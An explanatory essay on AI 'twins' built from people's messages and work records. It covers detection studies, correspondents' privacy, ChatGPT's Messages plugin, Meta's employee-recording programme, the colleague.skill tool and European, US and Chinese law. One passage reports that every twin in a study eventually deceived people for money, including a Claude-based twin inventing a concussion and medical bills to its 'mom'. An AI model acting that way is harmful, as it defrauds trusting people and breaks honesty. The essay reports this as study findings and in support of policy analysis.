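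Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Individual Turing Test* by using one Qwen model throughout. A volunteer gave them ten years of private messages. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years then ranked replies to everyday and opinion questions. Each set contained the volunteer's real reply and five machine-generated ones. Fine-tuning alone beat retrieval alone in 61 per cent of paired comparisons, and the two together beat retrieval alone in 69 per cent.

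Fine-tuning mainly supplied the volunteer's tone and brevity, while retrieval supplied opinions and tastes. When asked about films, the fine-tuned model gave a short, casual answer about genres, whereas the model with retrieval named *The Lord of the Rings* but sounded less like the volunteer. The Gemini twin had only retrieval and written notes on style, which may be why it exaggerated the author's habits.

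The friends ranked the volunteer's real reply first more often than any machine's. Five strangers, who had only a short profile of the volunteer, preferred the replies of a model that had a memory of the archive but no fine-tuning. The friends ranked that model among the worst, so its likeness to the volunteer is unlikely to explain the strangers' preference. Friends can compare a reply with years of remembered messages, while strangers can only judge whether it sounds like something such a person might write, and language models are good at plausible replies. The study had only one volunteer and twelve judges, so the size of this gap could easily differ for other people.

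### Fraud and relationships

A fraudster can choose targets who barely know Ruth, the accounts clerk. A landlord, a new client or a dating match knows little more about her than the strangers in that test knew about the volunteer. Unlike the judges in all three studies, these targets also aren't looking for an impostor.

Relatives may not be much safer. Shi and colleagues found that judges who often texted the person were better at spotting the twin, but friends and siblings who seldom texted them struggled. A grandmother who gets two texts a year from Ruth could be easier to fool than a colleague who gets ten a day.

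All the models in that study eventually took part in financial deception. Many refused a direct request, but asked for money once they had a payment handle to share. One twin built on Claude told its "mom" about a concussion and more than $2,000 in medical bills, and apologised for the car the parents had helped to buy. Judges consistently caught the machines by asking about recent events or the person's surroundings, but asking "Are you AI?" didn't work. An agent with web search could now answer many questions about the news, so it is safer to ring the person on a number you already have.

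Everyone Ruth writes to has a copy of the messages she sent them. The longest conversation in Wellyanto and colleagues' archive has 10,004 messages, and fine-tuning Llama on 500 examples was enough to match the best prompted model. An estranged husband could therefore build a twin of Ruth from the messages on his own phone, without hacking anything, and use it to write to her sister.

A twin that Ruth authorises can still do damage. When Wellyanto and colleagues gave an early prototype only the author's family messages from WhatsApp, it was polite and reserved. With only his Tinder messages, it was aggressively flirty. A twin that draws on the whole archive could use the wrong tone with someone, or repeat one friend's secret to another. If Piet, her colleague, learns that the twin wrote last month's sympathetic replies, he may start to doubt the older ones. Ruth may also not know what the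 twin promised him.

### The 2,949 correspondents

None of the lead author's correspondents explicitly agreed to have their messages used to build a twin. An ethics board approved the team's study with the twin, but a board can't consent on the correspondents' behalf. The lead author kept the raw messages on his own device, where he replaced names with codes and removed links, media and sensitive conversations. The processed messages then went to Google's cloud. During the games, a facilitator watched for leaks of other people's information and reported none. Afterwards, the team destroyed the processed messages and the search index.

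Destroying the messages was an effective safeguard because the team had never trained a model on them. It also means nobody can run the twin again to check the results. Redaction is a weaker safeguard because other details can identify a person even when names are removed.

Wellyanto and colleagues use contextual integrity, an idea the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, to describe the correspondents' grievance. On this view, privacy depends on whether information moves according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, not on whether it is secret. Those norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. If Piet tells Ruth about his divorce in a private chat, he expects her to remember it and perhaps to mention it to her husband. He doesn't expect a company to receive it or a machine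 to quote it to someone else, and he didn't consent to either by telling Ruth.

One objection is that norms change, and if most people connect their chats to an assistant, Piet will have to expect it. Nissenbaum answers that established norms should be favoured by default unless a new practice better serves the purposes of the setting. An assistant that finds the address Piet sent may well do so, but it is harder to see how a twin that imitates Ruth to Piet would serve the purposes of a friendship.

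European law largely leaves the matter to Ruth as long as her use is private, because the GDPR's household exemption then applies. The recitals give correspondence as an example. But the exemption is narrow. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2003 that it didn't cover a Swedish church volunteer who put details about her colleagues on a public web page, and in 2014 that it didn't cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. Ruth is probably exempt if she searches her old messages for Piet's birthday, but probably not if she publishes her twin or has it answer the wholesaler's customers. Wellyanto and colleagues think the exemption is unlikely to cover research like theirs.

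The exemption only puts Ruth's use outside the GDPR. Other laws, such as those on harassment or breach of confidence, still apply to her, and the company that supplies the model is still bound by the GDPR.

### ChatGPT in Apple Messages

In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT on a Mac search a user's texts, summarise group chats, draft replies and send them. It covers iMessage, SMS and the newer standard RCS. According to iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026), the user approves each message before it goes out. Proton, a privacy company that sells a competing assistant, notes that a user can also give lasting permission for a conversation.

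OpenAI's Messages plugin is an assistant, not a behavioural twin, but it gives a language model the same kind of archive that Wellyanto and colleagues used, and a user could ask it to reply in their own style. None of the user's correspondents has to agree to this. As The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* points out, one member of a group chat can expose the whole thread.

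Sataua (2026), in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, reported the reactions of two security specialists. Paul Walsh compared the plugin to spyware and objected that the people he writes to would "never be notified" if he installed it. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout thought "spyware" too strong, because the feature is off until the user turns it on, but agreed that it carries significant risk. The plugin reads messages on the Mac after they arrive and are already readable, and neither specialist claims that OpenAI has broken Apple's encryption. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* adds that people can't always know whether someone in a chat has given a chatbot access to it, which matters a great deal to a journalist's source.

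OpenAI replies that ChatGPT reads texts only when a request requires them and does not index the archive. The desktop app keeps conversations on the user's computer by default. If the user stores a conversation in the cloud, any texts in it are stored there too. They may stay there until the user deletes them, and may affect what ChatGPT remembers about the user.

According to this account, OpenAI does not copy everyone's archive on installation, but the account is less reassuring about the texts ChatGPT does read. Holland & Hart's *Is AI Reading Your Attorney-Client Text Message?* reports that OpenAI says it both processes and stores message content locally by default. But if a model on a server writes the summary, the relevant texts must still leave the Mac. Wire, a rival messaging company, adds that OpenAI may use conversations from consumer accounts to improve its models unless the user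 turns this off, which Piet cannot do.

The plugin needs Full Disk Access, a Mac permission that also gives access to mail and browsing history. On 2 October Apple announced stricter controls on this permission. Its notice, quoted in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (Gruber, 2026), warns that communication apps with this access can compromise the privacy of the people users write to. *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) links the announcement to a journalist's complaint that Meta's Muse agent had read his messages after he declined to connect them, though Heer finds the circumstances unclear.

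Apple's remedy, "very explicit user action", still leaves the decision to the user alone. It may also burden harmless software. In *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, the developer Michael Tsai (2026) explains that his spam filter needs to read mail but has to request access to everything, because Apple offers no narrower permission. Users also can't see what an app did with its access.

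### Rules for correspondents, and what each would cost

A builder can redact an archive without anyone's cooperation. But a twin built from messages with the names removed may not be able to recall who was on a trip. Someone also has to go through the messages. The lead author sorted his archive by hand, which meant rereading exchanges with former partners and with friends who had since died. Redacting in advance also doesn't suit an assistant that searches a live archive. Software would have to remove the names from each message before a model reads it.

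Notice would at least let Piet decide what to write in future. European law already requires a controller that obtains someone's data from another person to inform the person the data is about, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. An AI company could often claim this exemption, because it may have no idea who Piet is. Wellyanto and colleagues therefore want messaging platforms to give the notice, let people refuse for each conversation and allow them to withdraw access later. But some users need secrecy. A woman who has an assistant collect her husband's threats from their chat could be in danger if Apple told him. A notice rule would need an exception for her, and Piet could then never be sure that no one was reading his messages just because he had received no notice.

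A right to refuse would restrict Ruth more. If Piet could block the whole conversation, she couldn't have an assistant find an address he sent her or search her own messages to him. In a group of thirty, software would have to skip the messages of anyone who refused, which could make the rest hard to follow. Requiring everyone to opt in would make most old archives unusable, since some correspondents have lost touch or died. Tinder and Hinge already apply a narrower limit by letting users download only the messages they sent. A twin built from such a file can learn Ruth's style but not what she was replying to. None of these controls work while an app can read a local copy of the archive without going through the platform.

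A ban on training that still allowed retrieval would make deletion simple and probably make twins less convincing to friends. It would do little to protect Piet's secrets, because retrieval puts his actual words in the prompt. It would also do little to prevent fraud aimed at strangers, who preferred a model without fine-tuning. And it would outlaw harmless tools, such as a program that learns Ruth's email style on her own computer.

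A rule based on use would fit these harms better than one based on method. It could allow private search unless a correspondent has refused, while a twin that is published or writes to other people could use only messages from correspondents who have agreed. Shi and colleagues likewise excluded messages from everyone who hadn't consented, and the people whose messages they used ran the processing scripts themselves. Requiring consent means asking many people and losing part of the archive, but the study's results with 500 examples suggest that a twin can be built with much less than ten years of messages.

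Wellyanto and colleagues suggest a takedown procedure for clones built without permission. It is modelled on American copyright law, under which a website avoids liability if it promptly removes material after a valid complaint. Laws on voice and likeness might also support some of these complaints. The procedure could remove a clone of Ruth from a public site but not from her husband's laptop. Sites would also have a reason to remove clones before checking the complaints, so a politician could use the procedure to take down a parody. And Ruth would have to show that the clone imitates her, and the best evidence might be more of her private messages.

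## Meta's recording of employees' computer use

An employer can record almost everything a person does on a work computer, while a message archive holds only what people wrote to one another. In April 2026, Meta began recording how its staff in the United States used their computers, to train AI that could operate a computer. It announced no plan to copy individual employees, but the same logs could be used to train behavioural twins. Within two months, Meta found that anyone in the company could open the logs.

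### From launch to suspension

*Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) described the launch of the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). As employees did their jobs, its software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on a list of work apps and websites. When an employee asked about opting out, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop", according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. The monitored apps included Gmail, and Bosworth suggested that anyone worried about this avoid checking personal email at work.

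Flyers calling Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and urging staff to sign a petition against the programme appeared in several US offices in May, according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). An internet user, reasonableklout, shared the petition's text in *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*. The petitioners complained that nobody had shown them a completed privacy review and that some executives could opt out. They also predicted that the software would inevitably collect social security numbers and health information.

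At the end of May, Reuters obtained internal documents showing that the programme was larger than Meta had first described. Paul and Sterling reported that it drew on more than 200 apps and websites. It also captured emails and direct messages that people outside the United States sent to American colleagues. Some employees found that the uploads used up a month's home internet allowance within days.

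In a concession on 2 June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for exemptions, Paul (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*. Recording restarted automatically after each pause, according to heise online's *After protests*. A pause protects only people who know that something private is about to appear on the screen, so it would not help with an unexpected message from a doctor.

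On 18 June Meta discovered that other staff could access the recorded data. A first fix failed, according to Outlook Business, and on 22 June Meta told employees about the exposure in an internal security notice. It paused the programme that day. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* noted that the company told the magazine before telling its staff.

In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that the programme was still suspended rather than cancelled, and that participation would be optional if it returned. By then, more than 1,800 employees had signed the petition. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), published on a small site on 28 October, found no later change.

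### General agents and copies of individuals

Meta said it wanted to train agents to carry out office tasks on a computer. Suppose Lena, a project manager in its California office, copies a delivery date from an email, opens a spreadsheet, picks "delayed" from a dropdown menu and pastes the date into a cell. To build a general agent, an engineer would mix this sequence with thousands of others and train a model to predict each next action from what is on the screen. Learning that the date belongs in that cell doesn't require information about who Lena is.

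To build a twin of Lena, the engineer would select only her sequences and either train a personal adapter on them or store them for retrieval. The twin should learn that she marks a project as delayed two days later than her colleagues would, and that she writes to the supplier before telling her manager. Both cases use the same recordings, and building the twin additionally requires only a way to identify which sequences are Lena's.

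A lot depends on what Meta meant when it told staff it would "dissociate" the data from identifying employee information. It could have replaced Lena's name with a code and kept her sessions together, which would leave the data suitable for a twin. Or it could have cut the recordings into short, unconnected pieces, which would make a twin much harder to build. Even then, an email signature or chat window in a screenshot would often show whose piece it was. Meta said it could not look up or delete any one person's data. That may describe how it had organised the data, but it doesn't establish that nobody could identify Lena.

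One employee analysed the programme's log files with the help of Anthropic's Claude. She reported that Meta had attached MCI to its existing security software, which gave MCI access to code changes, web addresses, anything copied to the clipboard, and when each computer went to sleep and woke up. She wrote that someone could use this data to build "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job". Paul and Sterling reported that Meta's spokesman called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to address the specific claims.

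She warned about a model of a job, which could replace many workers without imitating any of them. Copies of individual workers raise further questions about who owns the copies and who profits from them. But if her analysis was right, some of the data suited a twin better than the agent Meta described. For example, the time Lena closes her laptop would be routinely useful to a model meant to predict her, but of little use to an agent that fills in spreadsheets.

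Meta told Roytburg that it would use the data for no other purpose, and told staff that it would not use the data in performance reviews. In leaked remarks quoted by Quartz (2026), Zuckerberg also ruled out surveillance and performance tracking. The promise about performance reviews would exclude a twin built to judge Lena. It is less clear that any of these promises would exclude a twin built to do her work, because Meta could describe it as one more agent for everyday tasks. A promise not to train, prompt or test any model on one identifiable employee's records would exclude both. Deleting the codes that connect a person's sessions would make that promise harder to break later.

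It is unclear whether Meta trained any model on the data before the pause. In the same remarks, Zuckerberg said that Meta was using the programme to give its AI model "a very large amount of content", which sounds as though training had begun. But Business Standard reported in September that Meta had not said whether it used the data to train models, and Token Runner found the accounts contradictory. If Meta did train a general model on the recordings, deleting them now would not remove anything the model's weights had retained from them.

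Meta announced about 8,000 job cuts in the spring. In July, 26 of the affected employees sued, alleging that the company had used AI systems, keystroke and activity-monitoring data and algorithmic rankings, among other things, to choose whom to dismiss. Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI*, reported that all 26 had taken protected leave, such as medical or parental leave. The employees argue that someone on leave cannot build up the activity that the scores depend on. Meta replied that people, not AI, made the decisions.

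The report does not connect the keystroke data to MCI. The programme had run for only about a month before the cuts, so any such data could have come from another system. A twin would still have the problem described in the complaint. If Lena spends four months on maternity leave, her log for those months is empty, and a model that treats the gap as ordinary behaviour will predict that she does very little.

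### How 45,000 tables came to be open

Bosworth had assured staff that the project had passed a privacy review and, according to Landymore's *Meta’s Program That Spies on Every Employee’s Computer Just Blew Up*, that the data would be "tightly controlled". The security notice in June concerned employee data in 45,000 tables in Hive, software that organises very large datasets into searchable tables. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reported that documents seen by the magazine listed "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people and performance data" among the contents. According to Quartz, one employee said the tables also held personal tax and medical records.

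Meta said it had "no indication at this time" that any employee had improperly accessed the data. An angry employee quoted by Quartz hadn't seen evidence of malicious access either. But Meta made the statement on the day of the notice, while it was still investigating. If it kept complete records of who had searched each table, it could later have established whether anyone outside the programme had done so, but it has not published such a finding.

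Bosworth conceded that the implementation had fallen short of the standards in the privacy review, which implies that he considered those standards suitable. Nobody has publicly explained the exact fault. With tens of thousands of tables, though, restricting access to the original is not enough. Each time an engineer copies or reworks the data, the new table needs the same restrictions, and a single permissive default can expose all of the tables.

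The most basic control would have been to let only named members of the programme open the tables, and to apply that restriction automatically to every new table. An automatic test could then log in each night as an ordinary employee and raise an alarm if it could open any table. This would take little effort and would probably have caught the fault before a member of staff did.

The employee who analysed the log files said that the programme stored data unencrypted. Encryption would have protected the data if someone had stolen a disk, but a company database usually decrypts a table automatically for anyone with permission to read it. If the permissions were wrong, Lena's colleagues could still have read her data unless a small team had held separate keys.

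Collecting less data would have limited the damage, whatever the fault was. Meta's spokesman said the programme was interested in how people use computers and not in the content on their screens. If so, the software could have blanked out the text of Lena's messages before anything left her laptop, and recorded only that she clicked "reply". The recordings would then have lacked the on-screen text that an agent must read to know which button to press, but Meta could have collected that data from volunteers using invented emails and accounts.

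Meta also needed a faster way to stop the recording. Four days passed between the discovery and the pause, and on the afternoon of 22 June the software was still recording some employees. Meta told staff that shutting it down everywhere would take time. A company that installs recording software on thousands of laptops should be able to switch it off from one place, and should test this before launch.

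### Why a worker's consent rarely counts in Europe

The GDPR does not ban employers from monitoring staff, but they need a legal basis and must show that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. Recording as broad as Meta's would have great difficulty meeting those conditions. Platformer's report slightly overstated the restriction when it said that European privacy law and worker protections prevent this kind of tracking.

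Consent is usually the weakest legal basis for this kind of recording. Suppose the wholesaler employing Ruth, the accounts clerk, installs similar software and asks her to agree to it. She depends on the wholesaler for her wages, her shifts and her next reference. In its 2020 guidelines, the European Data Protection Board considered it unlikely that an employee could refuse such a request without fearing or facing consequences. It accepted that consent can be valid where refusal clearly has no adverse consequences. Its example is a film crew shooting in part of an office, where employees who don't want to appear can work at equivalent desks elsewhere for the day.

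Meta's suggestion of an optional programme comes closer to that example, but it would need more than a "decline" button. Ruth's manager should not be able to see who refused, and no team should have a participation target. The software would also have to let employees withdraw. If Ruth agreed in March and changed her mind in June, the wholesaler would have to find her recordings and erase them, unless it had another legal basis for keeping them. It could not do this if it had made its data impossible to search by person.

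Asking for consent can itself be a breach. In 2019 Greece's data protection authority fined the Greek branch of the accounting firm PwC €150,000 because it had asked staff to consent to processing that it based on other legal grounds. This gave employees the false impression that they had a choice.

That leaves most private employers with legitimate interest, and a programme like Meta's looks weakest at the necessity step. According to WIRED, Zuckerberg argued that models learn from watching "really smart people do things" and that Meta's staff were more intelligent on average than the contractors it could hire. This might justify recording experts as they solve difficult problems, but it is a poor reason to record everyone to teach a model how to use dropdown menus, which paid volunteers could demonstrate just as well.

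### Article 88, works councils and impact assessments

Under Article 88 of the GDPR, member states can set more specific rules for employees' data, and employers and unions can do so through collective agreements. Those rules must protect workers' dignity and fundamental rights, particularly where monitoring systems are used at work. In a 2023 case about teachers' livestreamed lessons in the German state of Hesse, the EU's Court of Justice held that a national rule that merely repeats the GDPR does not qualify as more specific.

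The same court decided in December 2024 that an agreement with a works council cannot lower the GDPR's standards. A German company had copied employees' details to its American parent to test Workday, a new personnel system. The works agreement allowed the company to send some details, but it also sent others, including salaries and private addresses. One employee sued for compensation, and in 2025 Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded him €200 for losing control of his data. That amount would hardly deter a large company, although thousands of employees could bring similar claims.

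A works council, a body that employees elect to represent them, can act before any harm occurs. In Germany it has a right of co-determination over technical systems designed to monitor workers' behaviour or performance. The courts have long read this to include any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An employer that sincerely promised to train only general agents would therefore still have to negotiate with the council. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides, and until then the council can have a court stop the system. Dutch works councils have a similar right to withhold consent, while French ones must be consulted but cannot veto the system.

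A council could ask for the terms that Meta's employees lacked, such as a fixed list of apps, a deletion date and a ban on models of named workers. But it bargains for the whole workforce, so if a majority accepted the recording in return for job guarantees, Ruth would be bound by a deal she dislikes. The GDPR would still limit what the deal could allow.

Recording on this scale also requires a data protection impact assessment before it begins. European guidelines from 2017 list systematic monitoring of employees' workstations and internet activity as an example of processing that needs one. The employer has to describe the processing, justify its necessity, and set out the risks to workers and the measures against them. Where appropriate, it must ask workers or their representatives for their views. If a high risk remains despite those measures, the employer must consult the regulator before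 starting. When asked what kind of privacy review Meta had done, Bosworth replied "the usual kind?", which would not satisfy a European authority.

In December 2024, France's regulator, the CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 for a small-scale version of such monitoring. The company's software logged a worker as inactive after 3 to 15 minutes without a keystroke or mouse movement, and the company could deduct that time from the worker's pay. The software also took regular screenshots, and cameras continuously filmed the staff with sound. The CNIL found that the computer monitoring had no legal basis and that the company had not done an impact assessment. It took the company's small size into account when setting the fine.

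An older German case is closer to Meta's access failure. Managers at a service centre of the clothing chain H&M had for years kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs, which up to 50 managers could read. The practice came to light in October 2019, when a configuration error made the notes accessible to the whole company for several hours. Hamburg's data protection authority fined H&M €35.3 million in 2020. The fine was for collecting and using the notes, so H&M could not have avoided it by fixing the error quickly.

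British employers work under similar data protection rules but without a general works council veto. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, advised in 2023 that consent is usually unsuitable for monitoring workers. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure and associated trusts to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 leisure centre staff. Serco had not offered them a clear alternative, and the regulator thought the imbalance of power made them unlikely to feel able to object.

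### European messages on American laptops

Meta installed the software only in the United States, but it would also capture messages to Lena from Aoife, a hypothetical colleague in Dublin, when they appear on Lena's screen. Meta told its non-US staff that this would happen. Telling them is better than silence, but Aoife's only practical way to avoid the recording is to stop writing to Lena.

Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in Europe, that neither European employees' data nor the recording of screen content was part of the tool's "primary purpose". The GDPR has no exemption for data whose collection is not a company's main aim. It is less clear whether the law applies to recordings that an American company makes on American machines. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the campaign group noyb, told Paul and Sterling that much could depend on whether a regulator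 regards the capture as incidental or as monitoring. Meta's Irish company, which is subject to the GDPR, might also be held responsible for letting its staff's messages reach the software.

Sardeli's second objection concerned purpose limitation. Aoife wrote to Lena to get a project finished, and Sardeli considers feeding that chat to an AI model incompatible with that purpose. Meta could argue that improving its office software is a normal part of running a business. That might justify using chats to train a spam filter, but few employees would have expected their chats to help train an agent that could take over their work.

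Meta says it cannot delete individuals' data, but this may not excuse it from deletion requests. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller need not fulfil requests for access or deletion if it can demonstrate that it cannot identify the person, unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. Aoife could give Meta the exact words and time of a message, and a text search might then find it.

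### Notice laws and California's rules

American law usually requires employers only to tell workers about monitoring, and sometimes it doesn't require even that. The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts intercepting communications but makes exceptions for consent and for some ordinary business uses. An employer that announces its monitoring can often argue that staff consented by continuing to use its computers. The imbalance of power between employers and staff undermines consent in Europe, but it matters much less to this argument in America.

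Three states have laws that specifically require employers to notify workers of electronic monitoring. Connecticut requires prior written notice. Delaware requires either a daily notice or a single notice that the employee acknowledges. Since May 2022, New York has required employers to post a notice in the workplace and give new hires a written notice, which they must acknowledge. The penalty there is up to $500 for a first violation and $3,000 for a third. None of these laws gives workers a right to refuse monitoring or prevents an employer that has given proper notice from training a model on the recordings.

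The flyers at Meta cited the National Labor Relations Act, which protects employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a union. The Act generally bars an employer from punishing people for a petition like the Meta employees' petition, but it doesn't require the employer to grant what they ask. If workers have a union, the employer usually has to bargain with it before introducing new surveillance.

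California's Consumer Privacy Act goes further and has applied fully to employees' data since January 2023, as the petitioners pointed out. Lena can ask a large employer what data it holds about her, have that data corrected or deleted, subject to exceptions, and limit some uses of sensitive information. The employer may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate for the purposes it has disclosed. The law does not cover de-identified data, but a company that relies on this exemption must take reasonable measures to prevent re-identification and publicly commit not to attempt it. "Dissociated" recordings that still contained private conversations would probably not count as de-identified.

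A 2024 amendment to the state's law also answers part of the question about trained models that divided European regulators. It confirms that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it, which fits a twin of Lena well. Whether she could have the twin deleted is less certain, because the right to deletion covers information that a business collected from her, and an employer could argue that it produced the twin's weights itself.

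Regulations that took effect in January 2026 also require a business to carry out a risk assessment before it processes sensitive personal information, with some exceptions for routine personnel work. Sensitive information includes the contents of emails not addressed to the business, so recording an employee's personal Gmail would probably require an assessment. So would systematically observing employees to infer their performance, reliability or behaviour by automated means, which fairly describes building a twin at work.

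From January 2027 the same regulations also cover automated decisions about hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal. Employers must give notice before using such a system, explain its output on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out. But the rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. They would not apply if a manager understands a twin's forecast, considers other evidence and has the authority to reject the forecast. Meta has responded to the lawsuit over its layoffs by saying that people made the decisions. Any employer would say the same here, and workers would need internal records to challenge it.

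State legislators have tried to close that gap. In 2025, California's legislature passed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have barred employers from disciplining or dismissing workers based solely on an automated system's output. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October as too broad. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, introduced a revised version, SB 947, in 2026. Both bills concern decisions about workers, so they would do little to restrict an employer that recorded its staff only to train their replacement.

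## AI copies of named workers

In spring 2026, a gaming and media company in Shandong, China, made an AI copy of a human resources specialist who had resigned. The company used the specialist's chat logs, work documents and working habits to build a system that colleagues could continue to question. City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026) lists its tasks as routine HR enquiries, meeting invitations and spreadsheets, and quotes a colleague who found it "a bit dumb". The specialist had agreed to the copy and apparently thought it "kind of fun". Many people who read about it reacted less favourably, and an argument began over who owns a worker's experience.

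Caixin Global's *Chinese Firm Uses Employee Data to Build AI Worker* (2026) described the company as training an AI avatar and linked this to distillation, a method in which a small model learns from a large one. According to Workers' Daily's *My Work Experience Was Developed Into a Skill Package*, the copy's opening message said its answers would be based on documents the specialist had written in the job. This suggests that the copy may have used retrieval, a simpler method.

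Other workers had less choice. The same newspaper describes a Beijing internet company that required everyone in its core departments to run AI agents and keep feeding them records of their work, to train agents to imitate how they worked. Luo, Tang and Han's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry on Working* describes the case of Li Yao (a pseudonym), a former video editor. Nearly a year after resigning, she learned that her old employer was using a clone of her voice in new advertisements without her consent. Her clone is a deepfake rather than a behavioural twin, because other people write its words, but it has had more legal attention than the copy in Shandong.

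### How colleague.skill turns records into a copy

Much of the Chinese debate concerned colleague.skill (同事.skill), a free program that Zhou Tianyi of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote in four hours and published on 30 March 2026. A "skill" is a folder of written instructions that an AI agent reads when it needs them. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the program writes such a folder about a person.

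Suppose the wholesaler runs the program on Ruth, its accounts clerk. The program gathers her messages, emails and documents, and a language model reads them twice. The first pass produces a file on how she works, which might include "check payment terms with Piet before approving". The second produces a file on how she behaves, which might include "writes short messages, objects once, then gives way". The program joins the two into one instruction file, and anyone with the folder can have an agent follow either part or both.

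The copy is a condensed log in a prompt, with no fine-tuning, so it is as easy to duplicate or delete as any other prompt-based twin. Users can also correct it in plain language. If someone types "she would push back here", the program records the scene, the wrong behaviour and the right one, and rewrites the files. After Ruth leaves, her manager will probably make these corrections, and the copy may gradually come to behave as the manager would have preferred Ruth to behave. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that corrections can encode the editor's bias.

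They also don't claim that their copies behave like the people copied. They don't check, for instance, whether a copied engineer's code reviews catch the faults the engineer would have caught. The project had about 18,500 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, by late May, but a star is only a sort of bookmark. One engineer told *China Youth Daily* (2026) that present attempts are closer to "advanced AI search". A poor copy can still cause trouble if colleagues act on its answers, and a researcher interviewed for the same article worried that the person copied would be blamed.

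### Consent and employment grounds in Chinese law

China's Personal Information Protection Law has no equivalent of the GDPR's legitimate interests basis. An employer must usually either get consent or show that processing staff data is necessary for the employment contract, or for human resources management under lawful work rules or a collective agreement.

Luo and colleagues report an intense debate over whether a clone of a former employee can meet the second test. This looks difficult, because the contract has ended and using a clone to answer colleagues' questions about spreadsheets is not a way of managing the former employee. Gong's *Processing Employees' Personal Information During and After Separation Management* points out that employers have reasons to keep some records after an employee leaves. Those reasons do not in themselves justify using the records to build a copy of the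 employee.

That leaves consent, which the Shandong company had. Under the same law, consent must be voluntary, explicit and informed, and the person can withdraw it. The imbalance of power that weakens a worker's consent in Europe exists in China too. Fan Wei, a labour law scholar at the Capital University of Economics and Business, warned in *China Youth Daily* against employers using their position to collect data improperly. Someone who has resigned is freer to refuse, unless they still need a reference. But the specialist could not consent on behalf of any colleagues who had written to them about sick leave or pay.

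The nearest court rulings concern other disputes. *“隐形监控”之下，隐私安全何在？* (Tao, 2026), an article on hidden workplace monitoring, describes a case in which an environmental company accused an employee named Ma of faking sick leave. The company relied on WeChat messages that Ma had deleted and it had recovered. The Beijing Second Intermediate People's Court held that the company needed Ma's informed, voluntary and explicit consent to recover and collect the messages. It disregarded them and ruled that the company had ended Ma's employment unlawfully. The reasoning would help a worker whose employer copied private chats into a skill. It would help less with messages on a work platform, and Chinese courts do not have to follow one another's rulings.

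In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled on a case in which a media company had given a voice actor's recordings to a software developer, which used them to make an AI voice. The company owned rights in the recordings, but the court held that these did not include permission to clone the voice, and awarded the actor 250,000 yuan. Li Yao makes a similar argument against employers that claim to own the records. The court's reasoning is harder to apply to a copied way of working, because the Civil Code expressly protects a person's voice but not their judgement.

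An earlier ruling by the same court comes closer to protecting personality. Users of a companion app had made AI versions of a public figure with his name, picture and character traits, and the court found that the app's operator had infringed his rights in all three. Wang Tianyu of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Luo and colleagues that a copied voice, image or style of language may infringe personality rights if the public can recognise the person. Unlike a public figure, an accounts clerk would not be recognisable to the public from her messages, though thirty colleagues might recognise her.

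### Two sets of Chinese rules that mostly miss office copies

On 3 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on "digital virtual humans". Anyone who used personal information to model a person would need that person's explicit, informed consent, according to CGTN (2026). If the person withdrew consent, the operator would have to delete the data and deregister the virtual human. Consultation closed on 6 May. The measures were still a draft in August, when the law professor Chen Bing urged the government to bring them into effect soon (*构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*, 2026).

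China's draft measures on digital virtual humans would probably not cover the Shandong copy, even if the government adopts them unchanged. CTILS's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) quotes a definition that requires a virtual image "simulating human appearance", and a copy that only writes text has no appearance. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures* (2026) notes that the draft applies to services offered to the public, which excludes a copy that only colleagues can question. The measures would cover a company that gave its copy a face and had it serve customers, and the company could face a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it refused to correct a violation.

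Separate rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, much as a colleague skill does, but only if those services offer the public sustained emotional interaction. Hong Kong China News Agency reports that work assistants without such interaction are exempt. Someone who offered the public a companion modelled on a former boss might therefore have to comply, but the boss's company would not if it used the same files to run meetings.

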